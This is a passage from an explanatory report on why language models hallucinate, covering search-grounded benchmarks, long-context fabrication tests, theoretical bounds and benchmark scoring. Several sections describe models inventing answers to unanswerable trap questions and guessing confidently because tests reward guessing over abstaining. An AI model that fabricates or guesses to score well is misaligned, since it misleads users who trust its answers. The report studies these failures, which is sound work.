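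Google's FACTS benchmark points the same way, though less dramatically. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives separate scores for questions that models answered from memory and questions for which they could search:

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

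The two columns use different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much search helped. But the gap between the best and worst of these models shrinks from about 46 points to about 11, which suggests search can make up for much of what a model didn't store in its weights. The best of the three still missed about one question in six with search.

*HALLUHARD* uses specialised subjects and requires detailed claims so that models with search would not quickly master it. The Decoder's *new benchmark shows ai models still hallucinate far too often* concludes from it that hallucinations remain "a major problem, even with web search enabled". That conclusion is fair for a doctor or lawyer who needs a source for every claim, but it would be wrong to expect a 30% error rate in ordinary use.

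The results are also dated. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, that may do better. Only two of the tested models had search. The researchers left out Gemini's search version because their judge could not open its links, and the open models had no built-in search in the form tested. The figures are good evidence that search did not solve content grounding for two leading models of late 2025, but they don't show how large the problem is today.

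Fan and colleagues think that more computation and better tools for finding and reading documents would reduce unsupported detail in cited answers. They are less hopeful about obscure facts, because new ones keep appearing.

Their judge, GPT-5-mini, is some evidence for this optimism. It is smaller than the standard GPT-5 and did worse on the test itself, but when given the source text, it agreed with people on most claims. The searches needed to check ten answers cost about 11 cents, plus the cost of running the model. A search product could run a similar check on its own draft and remove the claims that failed. The check would miss some errors and delete some good claims, and a literature review with fifty sources would give the model hundreds of pages to read.

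## Longer context windows

A long context window lets a model read hundreds of pages at once. If the whole collection fits in the input, the model doesn't need a search, which could miss a page. For the headphone shop, the model would always receive both the 30-day rule and the exclusion for sale items.

Advertised context windows have grown from a few thousand tokens to hundreds of thousands, and some exceed a million. The 609 news articles that Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) used in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* come to about 1.2 million tokens. A lease or a short manual fits easily, but many companies have far more text than those articles, so long context can replace search only for fairly small collections.

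### How a model uses distant text

Attention is the step in which a model relates tokens to one another. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and gives the most weight to those that match best. If *q* is the query, *k*ⱼ the key of token *j* and *d* the number of dimensions, the weight on token *j* is

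*w*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q* · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

The model then adds up the values in proportion to these weights. The weights always sum to 1, so each extra token reduces the share left for the others. Suppose the token "1931" gets 10,000 times the weight of a typical irrelevant token. Among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, it receives about 91% of the total weight, but among 100,000 it receives only about 9%. A model can avoid this dilution because it runs many attention calculations at once and can learn to score the right token even higher. But a longer input requires a sharper distinction between relevant and irrelevant text.

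The number of comparisons grows with the square of the input length, so an input ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many.

The formula does not account for word order, so the model needs a separate way to represent position. Many models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. How well two tokens match then depends partly on the distance between them.

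A model has to learn from its training text how to use information at each distance, and it gets little practice with long distances. Most web pages are short, and even in a novel the next word usually depends on the last few sentences. Banerjee and colleagues note that training collections rarely contain passages that depend on distant text. A developer can extend the window by training on a limited amount of long text. The model will then accept a 200,000-token input but may use the distant parts poorly.

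### From one planted sentence to matching by meaning

*Effective context length* is the longest input length at which a model still performs nearly as well as it does on short inputs. It depends on the task, and early tests used very easy tasks.

The best-known early test, "needle in a haystack", requires a model to answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long text. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the hidden sentence is unrelated to the surrounding text, which makes it easier to find. Few people need a model to find one out-of-place sentence. RULER, a 2024 benchmark, added harder tasks, such as following a chain of linked facts and combining information from several places.

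The position of information in the input also matters. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information less well when it was in the middle of the input than when it was near the beginning or end, so an answer could depend on the order of the documents. The models they tested are now old, but the result influenced later experiments, some of which put the evidence at the beginning to make it easy to find.

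Most of these tests also let a model find the answer by matching words. If the question and the planted sentence both mention Dresden, the model can find the sentence without understanding much. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark short for "no literal matching", removes this shortcut. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and make the connection while reading thousands of words about other things.

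The two kinds of test can give very different effective lengths for the same model. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On QA-1, a set of questions about documents, its accuracy fell from 86.4% with 4,000 tokens of input to 77.0% with 32,000. On NoLiMa, it fell from 36.7% to 17.2%. The model kept almost nine-tenths of its short-input accuracy on QA-1 and less than half on NoLiMa.

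The method in that paper fixes part of the problem by adjusting the position encoding to suit the question. It raised NoLiMa scores by a large margin, to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000, but accuracy still fell by almost half between the two lengths.

Newer tests require more steps. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) cites OpenAI's MRCR, which hides several needles in one input, and Graphwalks, which requires reasoning over several linked steps. Banerjee and colleagues ask models to cite the lines that support each answer. In their version of NoLiMa, a model asked who cannot eat brandade, a fish dish, must name Stuart and cite line 1,284, which says he is vegan. A model that names Stuart but cites the wrong line may have guessed.

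### Length alone can lower accuracy

A model might do badly on a long input because it fails to find the right passage, or because it finds the passage but uses it poorly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated these two causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, put the necessary information at the beginning of the input and the question at the end, and inserted unrelated essays between them. In a separate run, they asked each model to recite the information and the question word for word.

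Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly after researchers lengthened them to 30,000 tokens. Its accuracy on those problems still fell by 24.2 percentage points.

The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, but accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler completely, so the model could attend only to the information and the question. The only difference from the short version was that the position encoding placed these two parts 30,000 tokens apart. The table shows accuracy without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

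| Task | Llama, short | Llama, masked filler | Mistral, short | Mistral, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

With no distracting text in the input, distance is the only obvious explanation. Du and colleagues connect the result to earlier work suggesting that training biases models towards the positions that occurred most often in the training data.

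Larger commercial models did much better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly and lost 7.0 points on school mathematics, 3.1 on programming and 1.0 on multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.0 lost a few points on two tasks and gained 6.2 on mathematics. The paper also reports very large losses for Claude, but it gives identical figures for two different tasks, so at least one row is probably wrong. The small models' losses therefore look more like a weakness in their training than a fixed property of attention, which supports the engineering argument.

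Accuracy also improved when Du and colleagues asked the model to copy out the relevant information first, then gave it only the copy and the question. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model can find the right information to copy.

### Questions the documents can't answer

RIKER, a benchmark by JV Roig of the enterprise software company Kamiwaza AI, separately measures what a model does when the answer isn't in the input, which none of the earlier tests shows. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) filled a database with invented tenants, landlords and sales agents, then used templates to turn it into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Because the database contains the correct answers, software can mark every response without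 a human or another model as judge.

Some questions need only one document, such as the monthly rent in a particular lease, while others need many, such as how many leases a landlord has. The rest are traps that ask about something the documents don't contain, like a person who is never mentioned or the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The right response to these is "unknown" or "not applicable", and Roig counts any other answer as a fabrication.

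GLM-4.6, an open model from China, fabricated answers to 10.2% of the trap questions when given 32,000 tokens of documents, 22.9% with 128,000 and 78.6% with 200,000, a length it nominally supports. Its accuracy on single-document questions also fell, from 93.6% at the shortest length to 47.3% at the longest, so it got worse at reading the documents as well as at abstaining.

This was the most extreme case, and only about a tenth of the 110 questions in the shortest test were traps. Roig asked each trap question eight times, so 10.2% is about nine wrong answers out of 88. Another model, Qwen3-Next, appeared to improve with length. Its fabrication rate fell from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 15.2% at 200,000, which Roig attributes to the small number of questions.

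A larger follow-up supports that explanation. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models with more questions and at several levels of output randomness. Qwen3-Next's odd result disappeared, but GLM-4.6 still collapsed.

| Model | Accuracy, 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 200,000 | Fabrication, 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
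| Qwen3-Next | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 91.2% | 80.0% | 71.7% | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5% | 63.9% | 61.6% | 28.7% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% | 17.6% | 10.5% | 46.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 71.6% |

Models that answered questions accurately could still fabricate often. With 32,000 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly but fabricated answers to 53% of the trap questions. Larger models did not always fabricate less. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fabricated answers to 26.5% of the trap questions, while the much smaller GLM-4.5-Air did so for 3.4% at its best setting. Roig concludes that resistance to fabrication depends largely on training.

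Accuracy fell most with length on questions that combined many documents. Qwen3-Coder-480B's score on these questions fell from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 61% at 200,000, but it still answered 82% of single-document questions correctly. Missing a single lease makes a count wrong. In the first study, the number of leases rose from 10 in the shortest test to 60 in the longest, so the longer tests probably required more counting as well as more reading, and length alone doesn't explain the fall.

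The test uses tidy, invented documents in English, while real documents contain scanning errors and contradictions. Roig presents the test as a minimum standard, since a system that can't extract facts from clean documents is unlikely to extract them from messy ones.

### How much of the window can people trust?

Roig's follow-up allows a rough estimate if a model counts as "near its short-input level" when it keeps at least 90% of its accuracy at 32,000 tokens. This test is generous because 32,000 tokens is already a long input. Six of the 26 models tested at 128,000 tokens pass, not counting a tiny one that scored below 30% at both lengths. None of the 11 tested at 200,000 tokens passes, though Qwen3-Next comes close, keeping 88%.

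Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, kept only 69% of its accuracy at 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek V3.1, released about a year later, kept 95% and answered 90.5% of the questions correctly. In about a year, the best open models became able to handle documents like these well at lengths of at least 128,000 tokens.

The limit is stricter if the main concern is invented answers. Five models kept fabrication below 10% at 128,000 tokens, but none did at 200,000, where Qwen3-Next had the lowest rate, 10.25%. Most of the drop from five to none is because four of the five don't support 200,000 tokens, so Roig could not test them there.

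Newer model versions don't always extend the usable context range. GLM-4.7 lost less accuracy than any other good model between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, but then lost 26 points between 128,000 and 200,000. A company that tested it only at 128,000 tokens would have missed the later drop.

Evidence on the leading commercial models is thinner. Du and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores on RULER's two sets of document questions declined mildly as the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, from 90.4% to 88.2% on one set and from 71.2% to 63.2% on the other. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its successors may do better. In October 2026, Banerjee and colleagues published tests of ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on inputs of up to a million characters (roughly 250,000 tokens). Each question required two facts planted in the input. With about 2,000 tokens of input, the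 leading models gave the right answer and cited the right lines at least 98% of the time. In longer tests based on NoLiMa, models often left out part of the evidence when an answer depended on two sentences, and they cited the right lines less reliably when the text contradicted what they had learned in training.

Those failures matter for grounding because a reader who follows an incomplete citation can't confirm the answer, though they don't show that the answers were wrong. There is good reason to expect the newest commercial models to handle well above 100,000 tokens on simple questions, but an advertised window of a million tokens is not evidence that a model can reliably combine facts from across the whole window.

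### What training on long text does to memory

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, question the engineering argument that a longer window is a pure gain. If a model can usually find what it needs earlier in a training document, training puts less pressure on it to store the information in its weights. It may then do worse when the document is missing.

The Johns Hopkins researchers trained models of 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from long books. They varied only the training window, which is how much of a book the model saw at once. At all four sizes, performance improved as the window grew and then declined. It peaked at about 2,048 tokens on tests of language understanding and on multiple-choice questions without documents, and at about 8,192 tokens for predicting text.

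In a second experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned existing Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were on the right subject. Models that trained with more relevant documents did better when the test included a helpful document. They did worse when there was no document, and worse again when the documents supported a wrong answer. The researchers call this "context addiction".

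They also offer a short proof that such a trade is possible. Let *I*ₖ(ρ) be the least information about a task that a model's weights must hold for a model with window *k* to keep its average error at or below ρ. For any longer window *m*,

*I*ₘ(ρ) ≤ *I*ₖ(ρ)

The model with the longer window can ignore the extra text and do whatever the other model does, so it never needs to store more. The inequality proves that a model can work with less stored knowledge, but not that training will produce such a model. In a further experiment with very small models, longer inputs made the models depend more on examples for some tasks and made no difference for others, including simple arithmetic.

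These results may not apply to commercial systems. The models trained from scratch were tiny by current standards, and their training data contained only books. The tests also used short inputs, and Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that the best training window depends partly on the length of the test. But a shortage of computation does not explain why models with longer windows did worse, since they trained on the same number of tokens as the others and used more computation. Two families of published models also show a similar pattern. The long-window versions of Phi-3 and OLMo 3 did worse on several benchmarks than the short-window versions, despite training on more text.

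If the effect carries over to larger models, training for longer windows would partly offset the benefit of scaling by weakening the stored knowledge that scaling is meant to add.

### Mistakes already in the input

A long window keeps everything that enters it, including the model's own mistakes. This is one reason models in Fan and colleagues' test repeated wrong references later in a conversation. *PHRBENCH* (2026) measures how well models recover from false statements in their input, using 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Each question has one version with true background information and several with a false statement inserted, such as a wrong rule or a misreported condition.

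Across 18 models, accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with the false statements. The newest model, GPT-5.2, had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%. In several model families, accuracy dropped more for larger models than for smaller ones. Larger models usually had more correct answers to lose, but they may also follow their input more closely.

The researchers also classified how each response handled the false statement. GPT-5.2 corrected it in 3.7% of responses, accepted it in 41.1% and worked around it in the rest. Qwen3-235B corrected it in 39.1%, the highest share, but still lost 10.8 points. Noticing the error did not always lead to the right answer. For 11 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of responses both corrected the statement and answered correctly.

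These figures probably overstate the harm, because the baseline included true background information, which may have helped. GPT-5.2's responses also averaged only about 45 tokens, so it showed little working, and it might recover more often if it reasoned at length. The benchmark doesn't vary the length of the input. It shows that false statements do damage once they are in the context, and a longer window gives them more chances to get in and keeps them there longer.

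### Long context or retrieval

Banerjee and colleagues found that, on questions about several news articles, a search returned at least one of the necessary passages far more reliably than it returned all of them. They also found that cutting documents into passages removes information such as the author or title, which a model needs to answer a question about what "Smith et al." reported. A model that reads whole documents avoids both problems.

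Their comparison gives long context an advantage, however. The long-context models received all the articles they needed plus only 20 others, while the retrieval system had to search all 609. The comparison also used only 50 questions. Banerjee and colleagues say that it measures the effect of search failures, not which approach is better.

However, *UNREAL* (2026) reports that a model did better on LOFT, a benchmark of long-context tasks, when it read selected passages than when it read the full input, regardless of how many passages it received. A model that can accept a whole collection may therefore still answer better from a small part of it.

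Retrieval is also much cheaper. Ten passages of 256 tokens total 2,560 tokens, while all 609 articles total about 1.2 million, nearly 470 times as many. At an illustrative price of $2 per million input tokens, each question would cost about half a cent with retrieval and $2.40 with the full collection. A provider can reduce the difference by storing and reusing the computation for documents that many questions share, but this helps less if the documents change often. Banerjee and colleagues report that earlier comparisons mostly found long context more accurate but substantially more expensive, which led some researchers to build systems that use long context only for harder questions.

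The choice between retrieval and long context depends on the question. To find the date in a particular lease, retrieval takes little compute and is probably accurate enough. To count the leases that expire this year, the system needs every lease, and with only a few retrieved passages it would confidently report too low a number. Long context is better suited to that question, but Roig's models deteriorated fastest on questions of this kind. Since the leases follow a standard form, a safer design would have the model read them one at a time, record each expiry date in a table, and leave the counting to ordinary software.

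Many systems can use search to choose whole documents and a long context window to read them. The search can then be less precise, because the window has room for some irrelevant documents. But in *UNREAL*'s tests on NoLiMa, irrelevant passages that a search had selected lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones, even though the right passage was always present, and the gap widened as the number of passages grew.

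## Whether some errors outlast every remedy

Larger models, search and longer inputs have each left some errors behind. Better versions of these remedies might remove those errors, so several computer scientists have looked for proofs that no version could. Their proofs mostly concern models that have to answer. A real system can decline, so the proofs' practical importance depends largely on how many useful answers it loses by declining.

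### A question for every model to get wrong

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that turns any string of text into an output, and compare it with a second program that gives the one correct output for every input. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with the second program on at least one input. This definition counts any mistake, including a wrong sum, so it is much broader than the one used in this report.

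The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models in rows and the questions in columns. Then choose correct answers that contradict the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
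| Model 2 | no | no | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Every model in the table is wrong at least once, and the same method works for an infinite list. If questions have more than two possible answers, the correct answer to each question can differ from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, and then every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. More training data can't help, because the list includes each model at every stage of its training. A model also can't remove all its errors by checking its own work, because the model and its check together form another program.

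This theorem has little bearing on error rates in practice. The correct answers in the table are chosen solely to contradict the models, whereas a bridge's opening date doesn't depend on any model's output. The proof also doesn't show that anyone will encounter the errors. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that an infinite set of inputs can have a very small total probability. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words, and on no others, would fail on infinitely many questions, but its users might never see a mistake.

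Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable training method, the probability of an error can come as close to zero as one likes, provided the developer knows something about how long the inputs tend to be. This isn't a forecast either. The proof doesn't assume any patterns in language that would let a model generalise from one question to another, so the data it requires could far exceed what anyone can collect.

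For some real tasks, nobody knows a method that is quick in every case. One example from Xu and colleagues is deciding whether some of the numbers in a long list add up to a given total. A model that always answers such questions quickly will probably get some wrong. But the invented citations and misreported findings in Fan and colleagues' test did not come from hard computations. Xu and colleagues also accept that their general theorem doesn't apply to a model that receives outside knowledge from a database or search engine, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

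### Facts without a pattern

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) ask how often to expect errors. They consider facts that no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Even if every sentence in the training text is true, a model trained to imitate the text will produce sentences of this kind, because the text contains them. The model has no way to distinguish true sentences from false ones among those it hasn't seen, and far more of these are false than true.

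The estimate of how often this happens uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species she hasn't recorded is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the facts in a training set appear exactly once, about 20% of the facts in new text of the same kind will be missing from the training set. The errors come from these missing facts, and the facts that appear once are used only to estimate how common they are.

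Their simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ *m* − *c* − 300*r* − 7/√*n*

Here *m* is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, *c* is the model's miscalibration, *r* is the number of true facts divided by the number of plausible falsehoods, and *n* is the number of training documents. Calibration in this theorem means that if a model produces each statement in a group with a probability of one in a million, the average frequency of those statements in real text is also one in a million. The bound assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

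For lunches, *r* is tiny, because there are so many possible combinations of person, food and place. For birthdays, 300*r* is about 0.82, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the formula gives a useless minimum below zero, a problem that a later theorem fixes.

### From writing to classifying

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid statements with a simpler task, deciding whether a statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. A language model can classify the statements because it assigns a probability to each one. A statement is classified as valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors, and as an error otherwise.

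Suppose the model gets a share *e* of these verdicts wrong, and there are |*V*| valid statements. The share of errors in its own writing is then at least

2*e* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. The reason is that both kinds of wrong verdict affect what the model writes. If it gives an error a probability above 1/|*E*|, it will write that error at least that often. If it gives valid statements too little probability, the rest of the probability must go elsewhere. The valid statements below the threshold can absorb only a little of it, and good calibration leaves little room for it above the threshold, so most of it goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each half of the test accounts for only half of *e*.

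Training tends to keep δ small because it adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions of the training text. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve those predictions.

For people the model has never read about, nothing separates the true birthday from the false ones, so it classifies them badly and must also write about them badly. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound for facts without a pattern:

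error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The singleton rate, *s*, is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears only once with an answer. |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. In the paper's example, 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training set, so a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. For a perfectly calibrated model, the formula gives a lower minimum, about 19% with a billion training examples and only about 8% with a million. The paper also proves that some calibrated model can get its error rate down to almost exactly *s*, so the bound can't be much higher.

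The 20% is a share of statements rather than people. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 birthday statements, of which 800 are about 50 celebrities and 200 are about people mentioned once each. The singleton rate is 20%, although 80% of the people appear only once. The bound also assumes that people ask about each birthday as often as the training text mentions it. Someone who asks mostly about neighbours would see a far higher error rate.

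### Errors the bound does not cover

The bound applies to a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet trained further to be an assistant. It also applies only to facts without a pattern. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes on sums, which follow rules, or on facts that appear many times in the training text. They expect most published articles to appear there more than once, so they suspect that invented references have other causes, such as limited model capacity.

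They also know of no clear statistical argument that a model must make mistakes about a document in its input, since a system can compare its answer with the document and remove whatever the document doesn't support. This bound therefore doesn't explain the content failures that remained when Fan and colleagues gave models web search, and better reading and checking could in principle remove those failures.

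Some errors reflect a poor model. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. More computation removed the error here, as expected from the engineering argument.

The bound requires calibration, but making a model less calibrated isn't enough to prevent falsehoods. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, measure "innovation", the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that a model with any innovation also produces falsehoods with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't prevent this.

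Their theorem still assumes that unseen truths look no different from unseen falsehoods. That is unrealistic for much of what models write, since a model can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it anywhere. The assumption is reasonable for facts like someone's birthday or what they ate for lunch, and there a model without outside help can avoid errors only by sticking to what it has read or declining to answer.

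### The way out, and why models don't take it

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never states a falsehood. It also breaks the calibration condition, because refusals to answer are far more common in its output than in ordinary text. In an article for OpenAI, they add that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some real questions have no available answer, but that a model can still avoid hallucinating on them.

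Models often guess anyway. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers blame the way most tests award points.

A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average, while declining scores nothing. Declining is never the best choice under this scoring, since even a random guess at someone's birthday averages about 0.003 points. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

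They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, the average value of a guess is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* exceeds *t*, so a model scores best by following the instruction. The table gives the average value of a guess under four scoring rules.

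| Chance of being right | No penalty | *t* = 0.5, lose 1 point | *t* = 0.75, lose 3 | *t* = 0.9, lose 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. The net score on AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each wrong answer, so a model does better to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. That is much better than having no penalty, but a 50% threshold would be reckless for drug doses.

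Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still earns points on average when the search finds nothing. If Kalai and colleagues are right, part of the solution is to change how people mark tests, which larger models, retrieval and longer context can't do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) made the case again in the journal Nature, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, focusing on tests that reward accuracy alone. The arithmetic of guessing is beyond dispute, but it is harder to establish how much of commercial models' behaviour it explains, because outsiders can't see how heavily developers optimise for these tests.

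### Calibration and discrimination

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, an instruction to abstain reduced GPT-4o's hallucination rate to 0%, but the model also declined 10% of the questions it should have answered. The test had 50 questions, so the model wrongly declined at most five.

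To decline the right questions, a model needs *discrimination* as well as calibration, which means its confidence scores must separate right answers from wrong ones. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is well calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella.

This also limits what Habib's plan to preserve calibration could achieve. An OpenAI chart that Kalai and Vempala reprint supports his diagnosis by showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But restoring the model's calibration would not guarantee that it could identify its own errors.

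Researchers often measure discrimination by the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

### What it costs to decline

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, to estimate how many right answers a model would lose by declining questions it was unsure about. They drew confidence scores for the right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. The scores had an AUROC of 0.71. They then had the simulated model decline every question below a confidence threshold, and raised the threshold until wrong answers fell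 from 25% of all questions to 5%. By then the model had also discarded 52% of its right answers.

The same reduction in errors would mean losing about 28% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.85, and less than 5% at 0.95. The table converts these percentages into numbers of questions out of 100.

| AUROC | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no abstention | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25% |
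| 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | 8% |
| 0.95 | more than 71 | 5 | fewer than 24 | less than 7% |

Even after all this abstention, about one in eight of the answers given at an AUROC of 0.71 is wrong, because the 5% target counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. A user would probably care more about the share of given answers that are wrong. Cutting that share to 5% would leave the model answering only about two questions in 100, based on a calculation from the distributions in the paper's appendix. This extreme result depends on the exact shape of those invented distributions at the highest confidence levels, so it is weak evidence about any real model. But it does show that a similar-sounding target can require far more abstention.

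Published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona and colleagues cite an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks for semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to a repeated question vary in meaning. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies, though both models are old.

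The AUROC also depends on the questions. A test that mixes questions about capital cities with questions about obscure bridges should produce a high value, because a model's confidence can be high for the first group and low for the second. If every question is about a fact the model has only partly learned, the value will be lower. A model's right and wrong answers may therefore be easier or harder to tell apart on a company's own questions than on a benchmark.

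### A conjecture about what models can know

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to avoid this tradeoff. Their evidence is indirect. Probes, which are small programs trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, work poorly on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Models also make some errors with high internal confidence, so no confidence threshold would catch them.

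The paper discusses a possible reply, that models do contain a usable signal of truth and researchers need better probes to find it. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists for the whole range of rare facts. It is hard to see how a model trained on no text about a bridge could contain the bridge's correct opening date. But declining to answer requires much less, only a signal that the training data didn't cover the bridge. The difficult cases are those where the training data included a little about the bridge, or something false.

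### Saying "probably"

Yona and colleagues suggest that a model could give its best answer and state how sure it is, rather than choose between answering and declining. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. If it declines them all, users lose about 60 right answers, and if it states them all as facts, users get about 40 confident errors. If it puts "probably" in front of each answer, users keep the right answers and have a reason to check.

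*Faithful uncertainty* means that a model's wording matches its internal confidence. To measure that confidence, researchers ask the same question repeatedly and count how many answers contradict each other. If a model gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened in six out of ten attempts and other years in the rest, its confidence in 1931 is 60%. "Probably 1931" would be a faithful answer, but "1931" without a qualifier would not. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the confidence.

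A model can hedge its low-confidence answers without having the right ones, so Yona and colleagues consider this more achievable than eliminating errors. But how much the hedges help a reader still depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.71, the simulated model could state 41 answers plainly, five of them wrong, and hedge the other 59, of which 39 would be right. That is better than refusing those 59 questions, but a reader who needs certainty would still have to check all the hedged answers and would get no warning about the five errors.

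Yona and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations, so a wrong date with "probably" in front of it doesn't qualify. The definition used here also excludes hedged guesses, because they aren't stated as fact, but hedging doesn't change the error rate.

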